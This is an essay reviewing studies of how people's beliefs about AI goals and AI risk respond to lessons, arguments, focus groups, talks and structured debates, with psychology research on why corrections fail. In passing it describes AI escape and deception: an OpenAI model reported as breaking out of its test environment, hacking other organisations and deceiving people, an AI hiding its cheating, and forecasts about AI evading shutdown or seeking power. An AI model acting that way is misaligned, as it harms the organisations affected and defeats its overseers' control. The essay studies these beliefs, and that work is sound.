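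The same limitation applies to the effects the researchers did find, since nobody checked whether the companion video or the warnings still made a difference a week later. Participants were also paid for their attention, and most had to pass a test on what they had seen or read. People read the news less carefully, and they may care more about who wrote an article than these participants cared about an anonymous narrator.

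### Students who trained their own language models

A longer and more active lesson did change what people believed about AI. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, studied 162 students in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university. The course had not yet covered machine learning. Before and after a homework task, students explained in writing why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text.

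For the homework, students used a web page called the Little Language Machine, which trains a very small language model on their own computers. One version has four million weights. Students chose a collection of text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the model's output change from random characters to fairly coherent sentences within minutes. They could change the text or the length of training and see what difference it made.

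Before the homework, the students' answers included 37 mentions of misconceptions, such as the belief that a model produces strange text because it has searched the web badly or mistranslated English into Finnish. Afterwards there were 10. Explanations based on the training data, such as too little text or text of poor quality, rose from 20 to 62. (Many chatbots can in fact search the web, but that isn't how a language model produces its sentences.)

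Pope and Tedre had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The homework also directed students' attention to the training data, which hinted at the answer their teachers wanted. Still, misconceptions fell by nearly three-quarters, and the homework probably contributed to that.

These misconceptions were probably easier to correct than beliefs about goals. A student who doubts that training data affects the output can switch the data from Shakespeare to children's stories and see the output change. Students also had no obvious reason to defend a mistaken idea about translation, since nothing else they believed depended on it. Whether a system has goals is harder to check, and the answer depends on what a person means by "goal".

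The students' new beliefs were about how a language model produces text. Nobody asked them whether such a system has goals or could resist its users, and what they had learned could support either answer. One student might decide that a model is only statistics drawn from its training data, and so cannot want anything. Another might notice that nobody wrote the rules behind its sentences, give up the mistaken belief that AI does only what its makers program it to do, and conclude that training could also produce goals that nobody chose.

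The homework may not have changed beliefs about goals. Chen and colleagues' machine video also taught people how language models produce text, and viewers' ratings of the models' mental capacities stayed about the same. The homework was much more thorough, but it covered only text prediction and not reinforcement learning, during which o3 came to follow its grader more closely.

A lesson about goals could use the CoinRun game instead. Students would train the agent, then move the coin and see where the agent goes. Before and after the lesson, they would say whether they think a trained system can steer towards an outcome that nobody chose, whether it would have to feel anything to do so, and how worried they are about advanced AI. A second class could train a small language model and answer the same questions. Comparing the two classes would show whether any change came from the lesson about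 goals or from spending a week on AI.

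## What happens when people are given arguments that AI is dangerous

Lessons on how language models work may not include any reason to fear them. Other researchers have given people explicit arguments that AI could destroy or disempower humanity, then checked whether they became more worried. These studies ranged from having each person read one short argument to having people debate for four months. Field tried a similar reading test with AI researchers, but it was too small to detect a modest effect.

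### One argument at a time

Katja Grace, who also led the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young wrote out ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. They wrote them for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and polled the American public to find out whether the arguments they considered weakest would also fail to convince other people. Their report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls it a "small and scrappy poll". About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

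Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again.

The first round puzzled Grace and Young. After reading an argument that AI is dangerous, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Those who lowered them often said they found the argument fairly compelling. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 80 polls.

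Grace and Young now think the cause was a list of counterarguments they had put under each argument. When they removed the lists in later rounds, estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument.

The counterarguments were only a sentence or two long. On AI Impacts' list, one reply to the argument about AI agents with harmful goals is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. If remarks this short can reverse the effect of an argument, the effect is fragile. However, Grace and Young compared different rounds and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways.

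Even in the main round, the rise could be due to chance. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if the direction were random, a gap at least that large would occur roughly 6 per cent of the time. The rise of 1.3 points was also small compared with the starting estimates, which had a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons started with much lower estimates, perhaps because a button for "less than 1%" made a low answer seem more acceptable.

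One of the eleven texts was a control. Like the others, it was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates.

This suggests that people who call an argument compelling may not mean that it changed their view of the danger. Some may have been rating whether the text was believable, and the claim that AI will produce a lot of music is easy to believe. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5, then lowered their estimate of the risk from 26 per cent to zero.

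### Arguments that do not need AI to have goals

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. The table groups the ten real arguments by their effect.

| Argument | Main idea | Does AI need goals? | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | No | Largest |
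| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | No | Largest |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | No | Largest |
| Second species | AI surpasses human abilities and dominates people as people dominate other animals | Not stated | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and are capable enough to succeed | Yes | Middle |
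| Inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most decisions over and lose control | No | Middle |
| Black boxes | Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work, so they may do harm that nobody expected | No | Small |
| Large impacts | AI will change society greatly, and great changes bring great risks | No | Small |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can harm everyone involved | No | Small |
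| Expert opinion | Many experts consider extinction or disempowerment a real possibility | No | Smallest |

The three most persuasive arguments would all hold even if AI had no goals. Someone who is sure that AI has no goals can accept that a terrorist might use it to design a weapon. The result also fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans are concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents harming it.

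But only about 45 people read each argument. If 20 per cent raised their estimates, that is nine people, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The order of the arguments could easily change in a second round. The four least persuasive arguments don't need AI to have goals either, which is a problem for any simple explanation of the results. Perhaps people respond best to dangers they can picture, and a group of people with too much power is easier to picture than "large impacts".

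Grace and Young did not ask participants whether they thought AI has goals, so the poll can't show whether believing that it has none weakened the argument about agents. Researchers could test this by asking about goals first and then randomly assigning people to read either the argument about agents or the one about catastrophic tools. If the belief is what weakens the argument about agents, people who hold it should respond less than others to that argument but similarly to the one about tools. Such a study would need far more readers than the poll had. Researchers would need about 200 people per argument just to distinguish an argument that moves 20 per cent of people upwards from one that moves 10 per cent.

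Grace was surprised that the argument from expert opinion failed, because people use it so often in public. A reader offered a good explanation. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, but the average participant started at 24 per cent. Anyone who trusted the experts therefore had a reason to lower their estimate, so the argument may have "failed" because people believed it.

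Results also depend on how researchers measure change. In a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate of public education about AI risk, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79 per cent said they had become more concerned, and 21 per cent said "much more concerned". The share who became more concerned was about four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' main round. The two studies used different materials, but they also asked different questions. People who have just read a warning may feel that they ought to say it affected them, and in Wilson's study they could say so without committing to any particular level of risk.

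### Messages that compete with one another

The Seismic Foundation wants the public to press governments for laws that reduce AI's risks. In October 2025 it tested messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

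Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A person saw each message about 3.3 times on average. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often would score zero.

Jobs scored highest, and children also scored well. Existential risk scored lowest overall, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The weapons theme did somewhat better than existential risk, which fits AI Impacts' result, since people could use AI to make weapons whether or not AI has goals. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest instead that people were already worried about global security.

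The ranking can help a campaign choose one message, but it is much less useful for judging whether people believe in the risk, because it measures only which messages people prefer to others. Even if all 18 messages had alarmed everyone, one would still have come last. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement. A person could agree with it and still find a message about losing their job more compelling.

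A theme's score can also depend on a single message, because each theme had only three. One message about mental health, in which a speaker says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score, which would otherwise have been zero. Better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than a message's style.

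Respondents did not estimate the risk before or after being given the arguments, or say whether they thought AI has goals. Seismic also did not check whether anyone signed a petition. In its focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

A campaigner's post from 2026, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, looks for the same pattern in what people do. PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. In a small town in Pennsylvania, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest. The townspeople also had a specific decision to influence, and would have had to live next to the data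 centre.

### A real incident in focus groups

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The aim was to learn how they react to messages about AI risk and to find a case for safety rules that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals. The sessions were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

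The script in the first round of dial tests cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other organisations and used deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed plausible, and participants brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious had expected that it could build up to catastrophic risks by starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to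 children, but it found that it also needed a real example.

Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable", but it gives no figures and doesn't say how many people took part. The second script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that AI is making people dumber. Participants had disliked the earlier claim because they didn't think AI was making *them* dumber. The incident probably helped, but any of the other changes could have too.

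It is also unclear what participants concluded from the incident, because Engagious doesn't report it. They may have concluded that an AI system can pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended, or that OpenAI was careless. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* argues for the second conclusion, describing the incident as "a chain of poor human decisions" rather than a rogue AI escaping. Both could be true, since people can leave a security gap and a system can exploit it in pursuit of its task. But only people who drew the first conclusion would have changed their minds about whether AI has goals.

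The script warned first that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and then that AI might threaten humanity on its own. A participant could therefore have become more worried about catastrophe while still believing that AI has no goals.

In the first round, participants supported all six regulatory policies that Engagious proposed, including government testing and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

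### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand human goals and values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

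Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

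The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments:

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
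| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

None of the ten experts moved up. If they had been as likely to do so as the rest of the audience, the chance of this would have been only about 1 per cent. Two moved down, which is too few to establish a trend. The question was about familiarity with the arguments, so these people may not have been experts in AI. Someone who already knows the arguments well has less to learn from hearing them again.

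If hearing the arguments makes people more worried, though, those who had read a great deal about them should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and they did not. The effect of an argument may fade with time, or people may later come across good replies to it. Or newcomers who give up an evening for a talk with this title may be unusually worried to begin with. Both surveys took place on the same evening, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

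The measure of familiarity also has a problem, because people answered that question only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new and alarming arguments might have chosen "a little" because they had realised how little they knew. The talk would then have affected both their answer about familiarity and their estimate of risk.

This audience differed greatly from the general public. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some may have given higher estimates afterwards because they thought the organisers expected it, although the surveys were anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who completed both. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk, was an author of the paper and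 leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI.

The question required people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so anyone who trusted governments to step in had to set aside that reason for optimism. Kestin and Soares did not ask people why they moved up. They could have done so because they came to believe that AI can have dangerous goals, because they came to expect faster progress, or because Soares seemed knowledgeable.

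### Eight weeks of debate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time to persuade one another, in a tournament where specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) discussed threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

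Some readers doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to make time for them among a dozen other questions.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project that tested this explanation. It ran in April and May 2023 and brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI safety, funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

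The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

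They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

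The gap shrank by about 5 points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

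At the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Sceptics listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for concern, so they knew why a machine without a survival instinct might protect itself. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments was not keeping these sceptics from worrying. It is weak evidence about people who have never heard them, because the organisers chose sceptics who had already given low forecasts and defended them well.

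People are this stubborn about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, but few abandoned their original theory.

### What would change the forecasters' minds

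The organisers also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers used these answers to calculate participants' forecasts of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives the median forecast in each case.

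| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | 17% | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 17.8% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
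| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples show AI models in different fields pursuing instrumental goals | 21% | 21% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

Learning the answer to the question about evaluators, which named METR (then called ARC Evals) as an organisation that might carry out the tests, would do the most to bring the two sides together. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would narrow their disagreement more than learning the answer to any other question.

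Even so, it would do little to settle the disagreement. In a typical pair, a sceptic whom the researchers call Blake started at 0.20 per cent and a concerned participant called Yael at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points.

- If evaluators find these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5 per cent, a gap of about 30.3 points.
- If they do not, Blake would stay at about 0.20 per cent and Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent, a gap of 19.2 points.
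- Combining their two forecasts gives a 22 per cent chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

Learning the answer would therefore reduce the disagreement by only about one point on average. Most of that reduction would come from Yael worrying less if evaluators did not find the abilities. If they found them, the two would disagree more than before.

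Sceptics as a group would respond more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold, to 1 per cent, if AI were found to be able to evade shutdown, but considered such a finding only 1 per cent likely. Very low forecasts also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it above 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of holding a 1 per cent forecast already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent.

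Sceptical forecasters generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Engagious' focus groups reacted in much the same way, although they had spent far less time on the subject. However, the forecasters were only predicting their own reactions, and could be wrong.

The two sides also trusted different people. If the named safety researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics would learn most if other superforecasters changed their minds.

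### How much of the disagreement was about goals

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement about the future of AI: how soon it will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Many sceptics doubted that AI would seek power by default. Some expected it to remain more like a tool than an agent, with effects similar to those of the internet. Sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that people in remote places would survive, and that engineers would probably solve the control problems.

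The question about peer-reviewed examples of instrumental goals comes closest to testing whether the belief about goals was decisive. The median sceptic gave such examples a 14 per cent chance of appearing by 2030, compared with 65 per cent for the median concerned participant. Yet by the researchers' measure, knowing the answer had no value to the median person in either group. One concerned participant thought such behaviour would be easy to demonstrate, while a sceptic thought a demonstration would just mean people wouldn't trust AI to act as an agent.

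These sceptics doubted that researchers would soon find instrumental goals in AI, but most did not expect such a finding to make them much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues caution that the question's wording may partly explain this, since both sides considered instrumental goals important and responded more to questions about shutdown. An AI system that evades shutdown outside the laboratory is harder to dismiss than a published example, which could be harmless and confined to a laboratory.

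The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. Their median forecast was a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, almost the same as the concerned group's 88 per cent. They saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40 per cent. The median sceptic expected that in 2450 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

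The medians from before and after the debate cover only the chance of catastrophe by 2100. A sceptic could have become much more willing to believe that AI will develop dangerous goals, and still have given an estimate near 0.1 per cent afterwards because they thought killing everyone by 2100 would be too difficult for it.

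## Why beliefs about AI goals survive correction

The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the question, and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe barely changed. Nobody recorded whether they had changed their minds about AI's goals. Field asked researchers about AI's goals before and after a short reading, but his test was too small to be conclusive.

Most of the possible explanations therefore come from research on other subjects. Five are plausible, and several could be true of the same person. Some would explain why people keep believing that AI has no goals, and others why they might give up that belief and still not worry. In most cases, applying the explanation to AI goes beyond what the original researchers claimed.

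### Putting AI in the wrong category

The psychologist Michelene Chi separates mistakes about details from mistakes about what kind of thing something is. Some students get a detail wrong and believe that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. They are right that an organ does this, so a teacher only has to replace "heart" with "lungs" (Chi, 2013, *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*). Such corrections usually work. In one study, 12 eighth-grade students held 31 false beliefs about blood circulation, and reading a text that contradicted those beliefs corrected 71 per cent of them (described in Chi, 2008, *Three Types of Conceptual Change*).

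A student who thinks coldness flows out of ice into water is harder to help. If a teacher tells her that ice contains no coldness, she may look for another substance in it, when she needs to stop thinking of heat as a substance. People infer a thing's properties from the category they put it in, and contradicting one of their beliefs about it doesn't change the category.

Some category mistakes are easy to correct. A child who thinks a whale is a fish can learn that it is a mammal, because she already knows about mammals. Chi expects correction to be difficult when people don't realise they have put something in the wrong category, or when they have never learned the right one.

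People also resist some changes of category more than others. In one line of research, five-year-olds accepted that changing a skunk's fur could turn it into a raccoon, but they did not accept that any alteration could turn a live dog into a toy.

Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may not see a program as the kind of thing that can have goals. If they read that an AI system hid its cheating, they may call it a malfunction, just as some children who learn that the Earth is round picture it as flat and round, like a pancake. Calling the system an "agent" may not help much if the only agents they know are people and animals, which have feelings and survival instincts. They may need a category for things like chess programs and guided missiles, which steer towards outcomes without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything.

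If this is the obstacle, evidence about AI should persuade people much more once they have learned that category. The explanation is wrong if the same evidence is equally persuasive to people who haven't learned it.

The existing studies don't support a strong version of Chi's account. Participants in the Corion experiments accepted within minutes that an assistant could feel nothing and still choose its own goals. Weisman and colleagues found that people group working toward a goal with seeing and remembering, not with hunger and pain. So for many people the mistake is probably more like thinking whales are fish than thinking heat is a substance. The beliefs that cluster around "tool" and "agent" in Field's survey fit Chi's account, but they also fit several others.

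Chi took her examples from science partly because people can agree on the right answer there. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or an agent, so thinking of it as a tool isn't in itself a mistake. It is a mistake, though, to conclude that a tool cannot have goals in the functional sense.

### Giving up one reason and keeping the conclusion

In his debate with Russell, LeCun went from arguing about evolved drives to arguing about safeguards, but his conclusion changed little. Many people could do the same, because they can have several reasons for believing that AI is not a serious danger.

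Suppose a woman thinks that a catastrophe would require AI to have dangerous goals, people to fail to switch it off, and the AI to be capable of overpowering everyone. She gives the first condition a probability of 0.1, and each later one a probability of 0.1 if the earlier ones are met.

- At first, she puts the risk at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.
- A correction convinces her that dangerous goals are likely, with a probability of 0.9. The risk rises to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent.
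- If she then decides that the off switch is more reliable than she had thought, and lowers the chance of its failing to 0.02, the risk falls back to 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0018, or about 0.2 per cent.

In the second step, she has completely changed her mind about goals and increased her estimate ninefold, but she could still reasonably say that she isn't worried, without inventing any excuses. She substitutes one reason for another only in the third step, and even that may be justified if she has learned something new about off switches.

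The closest case in Chi's work is a student who wrote a computer program to express her ideas about motion. She expected it to identify gravity as the cause of an apple's fall. When it didn't, she rewrote one rule after another but never questioned her assumption that every motion needs a source of force. Chi stresses that the student was willing to change. The parallel with beliefs about AI goals is loose, because the student was repairing a theory, not defending a conclusion.

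If people respond to a correction about AI goals by switching to other reasons for not worrying, they should agree with those reasons more strongly than a control group does. If they don't, they were probably relying on those reasons all along.

The studies of AI risk show that people often have several reasons for dismissing it, but they don't show that people look for new reasons after a correction. Some people who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not capable of harm gave other reasons in the same short answer. The median sceptical forecaster didn't expect published examples of instrumental goals to change their estimate much. Field's reading test had roughly the right design to detect whether people replace a corrected reason with a new one, but it had too few participants.

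### Corrected information that people keep using

People can remember a correction and still reason as though they had never heard it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 81 students a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Most of the students read an early report that paint and gas cylinders had been carelessly stored in a closet. Some of these students later read that the closet had been empty. Others read this and also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

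The students then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The table shows the average number of their conclusions that fitted each cause.

| What the students read | Fitted the paint and gas | Fitted arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
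| An empty closet from the start, and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95 per cent of the students who received it could recall it afterwards. The correction worked much better when it also gave another cause, but these students still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read about them.

Johnson and Seifert explain this by the false information's role in the story. It accounts for the explosions and toxic smoke, and removing it leaves those events without a cause. In a related experiment, some students read that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street. Most remembered this, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. The timing of the correction seems to matter less. In Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), students drew as many conclusions from the false report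 when the correction came immediately after it as when the correction came several messages later.

The effect is sometimes weaker. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated the warehouse experiment online with 78 people and found that a plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. Their results couldn't show whether adding arson as a cause reduced these references further.

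The belief that AI has no goals also explains why a chatbot answers a question and then stops, which people see every day. Someone who learns that AI can have goals may no longer know why it is so obedient. They might agree with the correction when asked directly, then assume a week later that an AI system running a power station would do as it was told. A better correction would also explain the obedience. For example, it could explain that training has made helpful answers more likely but does not guarantee obedience when following an instruction would earn less reward.

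A fair test would use people who have accepted a correction to the belief that AI has no goals. If continued influence is the cause, they should still reason about new cases as if AI had no goals, but less often if the correction came with another explanation for AI's obedience. If their reasoning changes as soon as they accept the correction, continued influence isn't the cause.

None of the studies of beliefs about AI tested this. Pope and Tedre's students gave up many misconceptions after learning a new explanation for strange text, but no other class received a plain denial for comparison. The warehouse students had also formed their false belief only minutes earlier, while most adults have thought of computers as obedient machines for decades.

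### Intuitions about what motivates people

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, has a different explanation for why warnings about AI sound strange. He proposes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) that human brains have a built-in source of reward, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. It also works when nobody is there, because people imagine what their friends and heroes would think.

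Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is behind much of what people consider normal. People saving for a car usually enjoy saving, he thinks, because they feel proud of it straight away, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for a reward in three months. People expect a helper to stop if the person being helped objects. They also expect goals to change as someone matures, and they distrust anyone who carries out a long plan that nobody around them admires. Byrnes gives the example of people who take a highly paid job to donate the money. Many listeners assume they really want the salary and status.

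Researchers who think AI will be hard to control usually imagine a system with no Approval Reward. Such a system would try to keep its goals from changing and would treat human objections only as obstacles. Readers who have never met a mind like that may find the description absurd. They can easily picture a machine that wants nothing, or a humanlike mind that cares what others think, and neither seems likely to wipe out humanity.

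Byrnes expects ruthless AI but treats the question as open. He acknowledges that language models, which learn from human writing, behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and he says he can't tell whether this will last as they become more powerful. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. A reader objected that developers are already building sophisticated AI that doesn't ruthlessly maximise anything. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, does maximise ruthlessly, and that nobody knows any other way to build a superhuman Go player. If the reader is right about future systems, ordinary intuition may be a good guide to them.

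This explanation is mainly about the conclusion, since a person can accept that AI has goals and still assume that it will care about approval. Byrnes offers no experiment, but his account could be tested by having participants read about an AI system that pursues goals and telling half of them that it doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. The extra detail should make the system seem more dangerous and the warnings about AI seem less strange. If it does neither, his account becomes much less convincing.

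The evidence is mixed. In the 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, people who saw more mind in language models tended to see less existential risk, as we would expect if they imagined a mind that cares about others. But most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought subjective experience would make AI more dangerous, so people evidently don't assume that a machine with feelings must be kind. Neither survey included questions about approval.

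### Good reasons not to be persuaded

People may also keep their beliefs because the case against them is not strong enough. Much of the argument for AI risk is about systems that don't exist yet, and experts disagree about it. The people making the argument often have a stake in it. Soares, for example, was discussing his own book at Harvard. Some prominent doubters also have a stake, including Andreessen, who invests in technology companies.

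Whether an argument should change someone's mind depends on how likely they would have been to hear it if it were wrong. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.1 probability that advanced AI will have dangerous goals. He then hears a convincing talk. He thinks the chance of hearing one is 0.9 if the danger is real, and still 0.6 if it isn't, because a skilled speaker can make a good case for almost anything. His new estimate should be:

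(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

It can be reasonable to hear a talk about AI risk, find no flaw in it and hardly change one's mind. A careful demonstration is stronger evidence if it would rarely succeed when there was no danger. If a listener gives such a success a probability of only 0.1, his estimate of the danger should rise to 0.5.

Some researchers explain continued influence in a similar way. In the warehouse experiment, the student has two contradictory reports and no proof that the later one is right. Madsen (2020) argues in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that it can be correct to keep giving the first report some weight, depending on how reliable each source seems. Most of the 101 people in that study shared the assumptions about sources that this reasoning requires, though very few could do the full calculation. Consistent with this, Greta Arancia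 Sanna and David Lagnado found in four experiments that people took account of how reliable the sources of both the false information and the correction were (*Belief updating in the face of misinformation*, Usher Institute).

If people's refusal to change their minds is reasonable, they should respond more to strong evidence than to speculation, and more to a source with nothing to gain than to one with a stake in the answer. If they dismissed a clear demonstration from a source they trusted as readily as a speculative essay, their refusal would need another explanation.

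The little evidence available mostly fits, though none of it is firm. Participants in Engagious' focus groups responded better to a real incident than to warnings from AI executives, and the sceptical forecasters expected demonstrations to affect them more than theory would.

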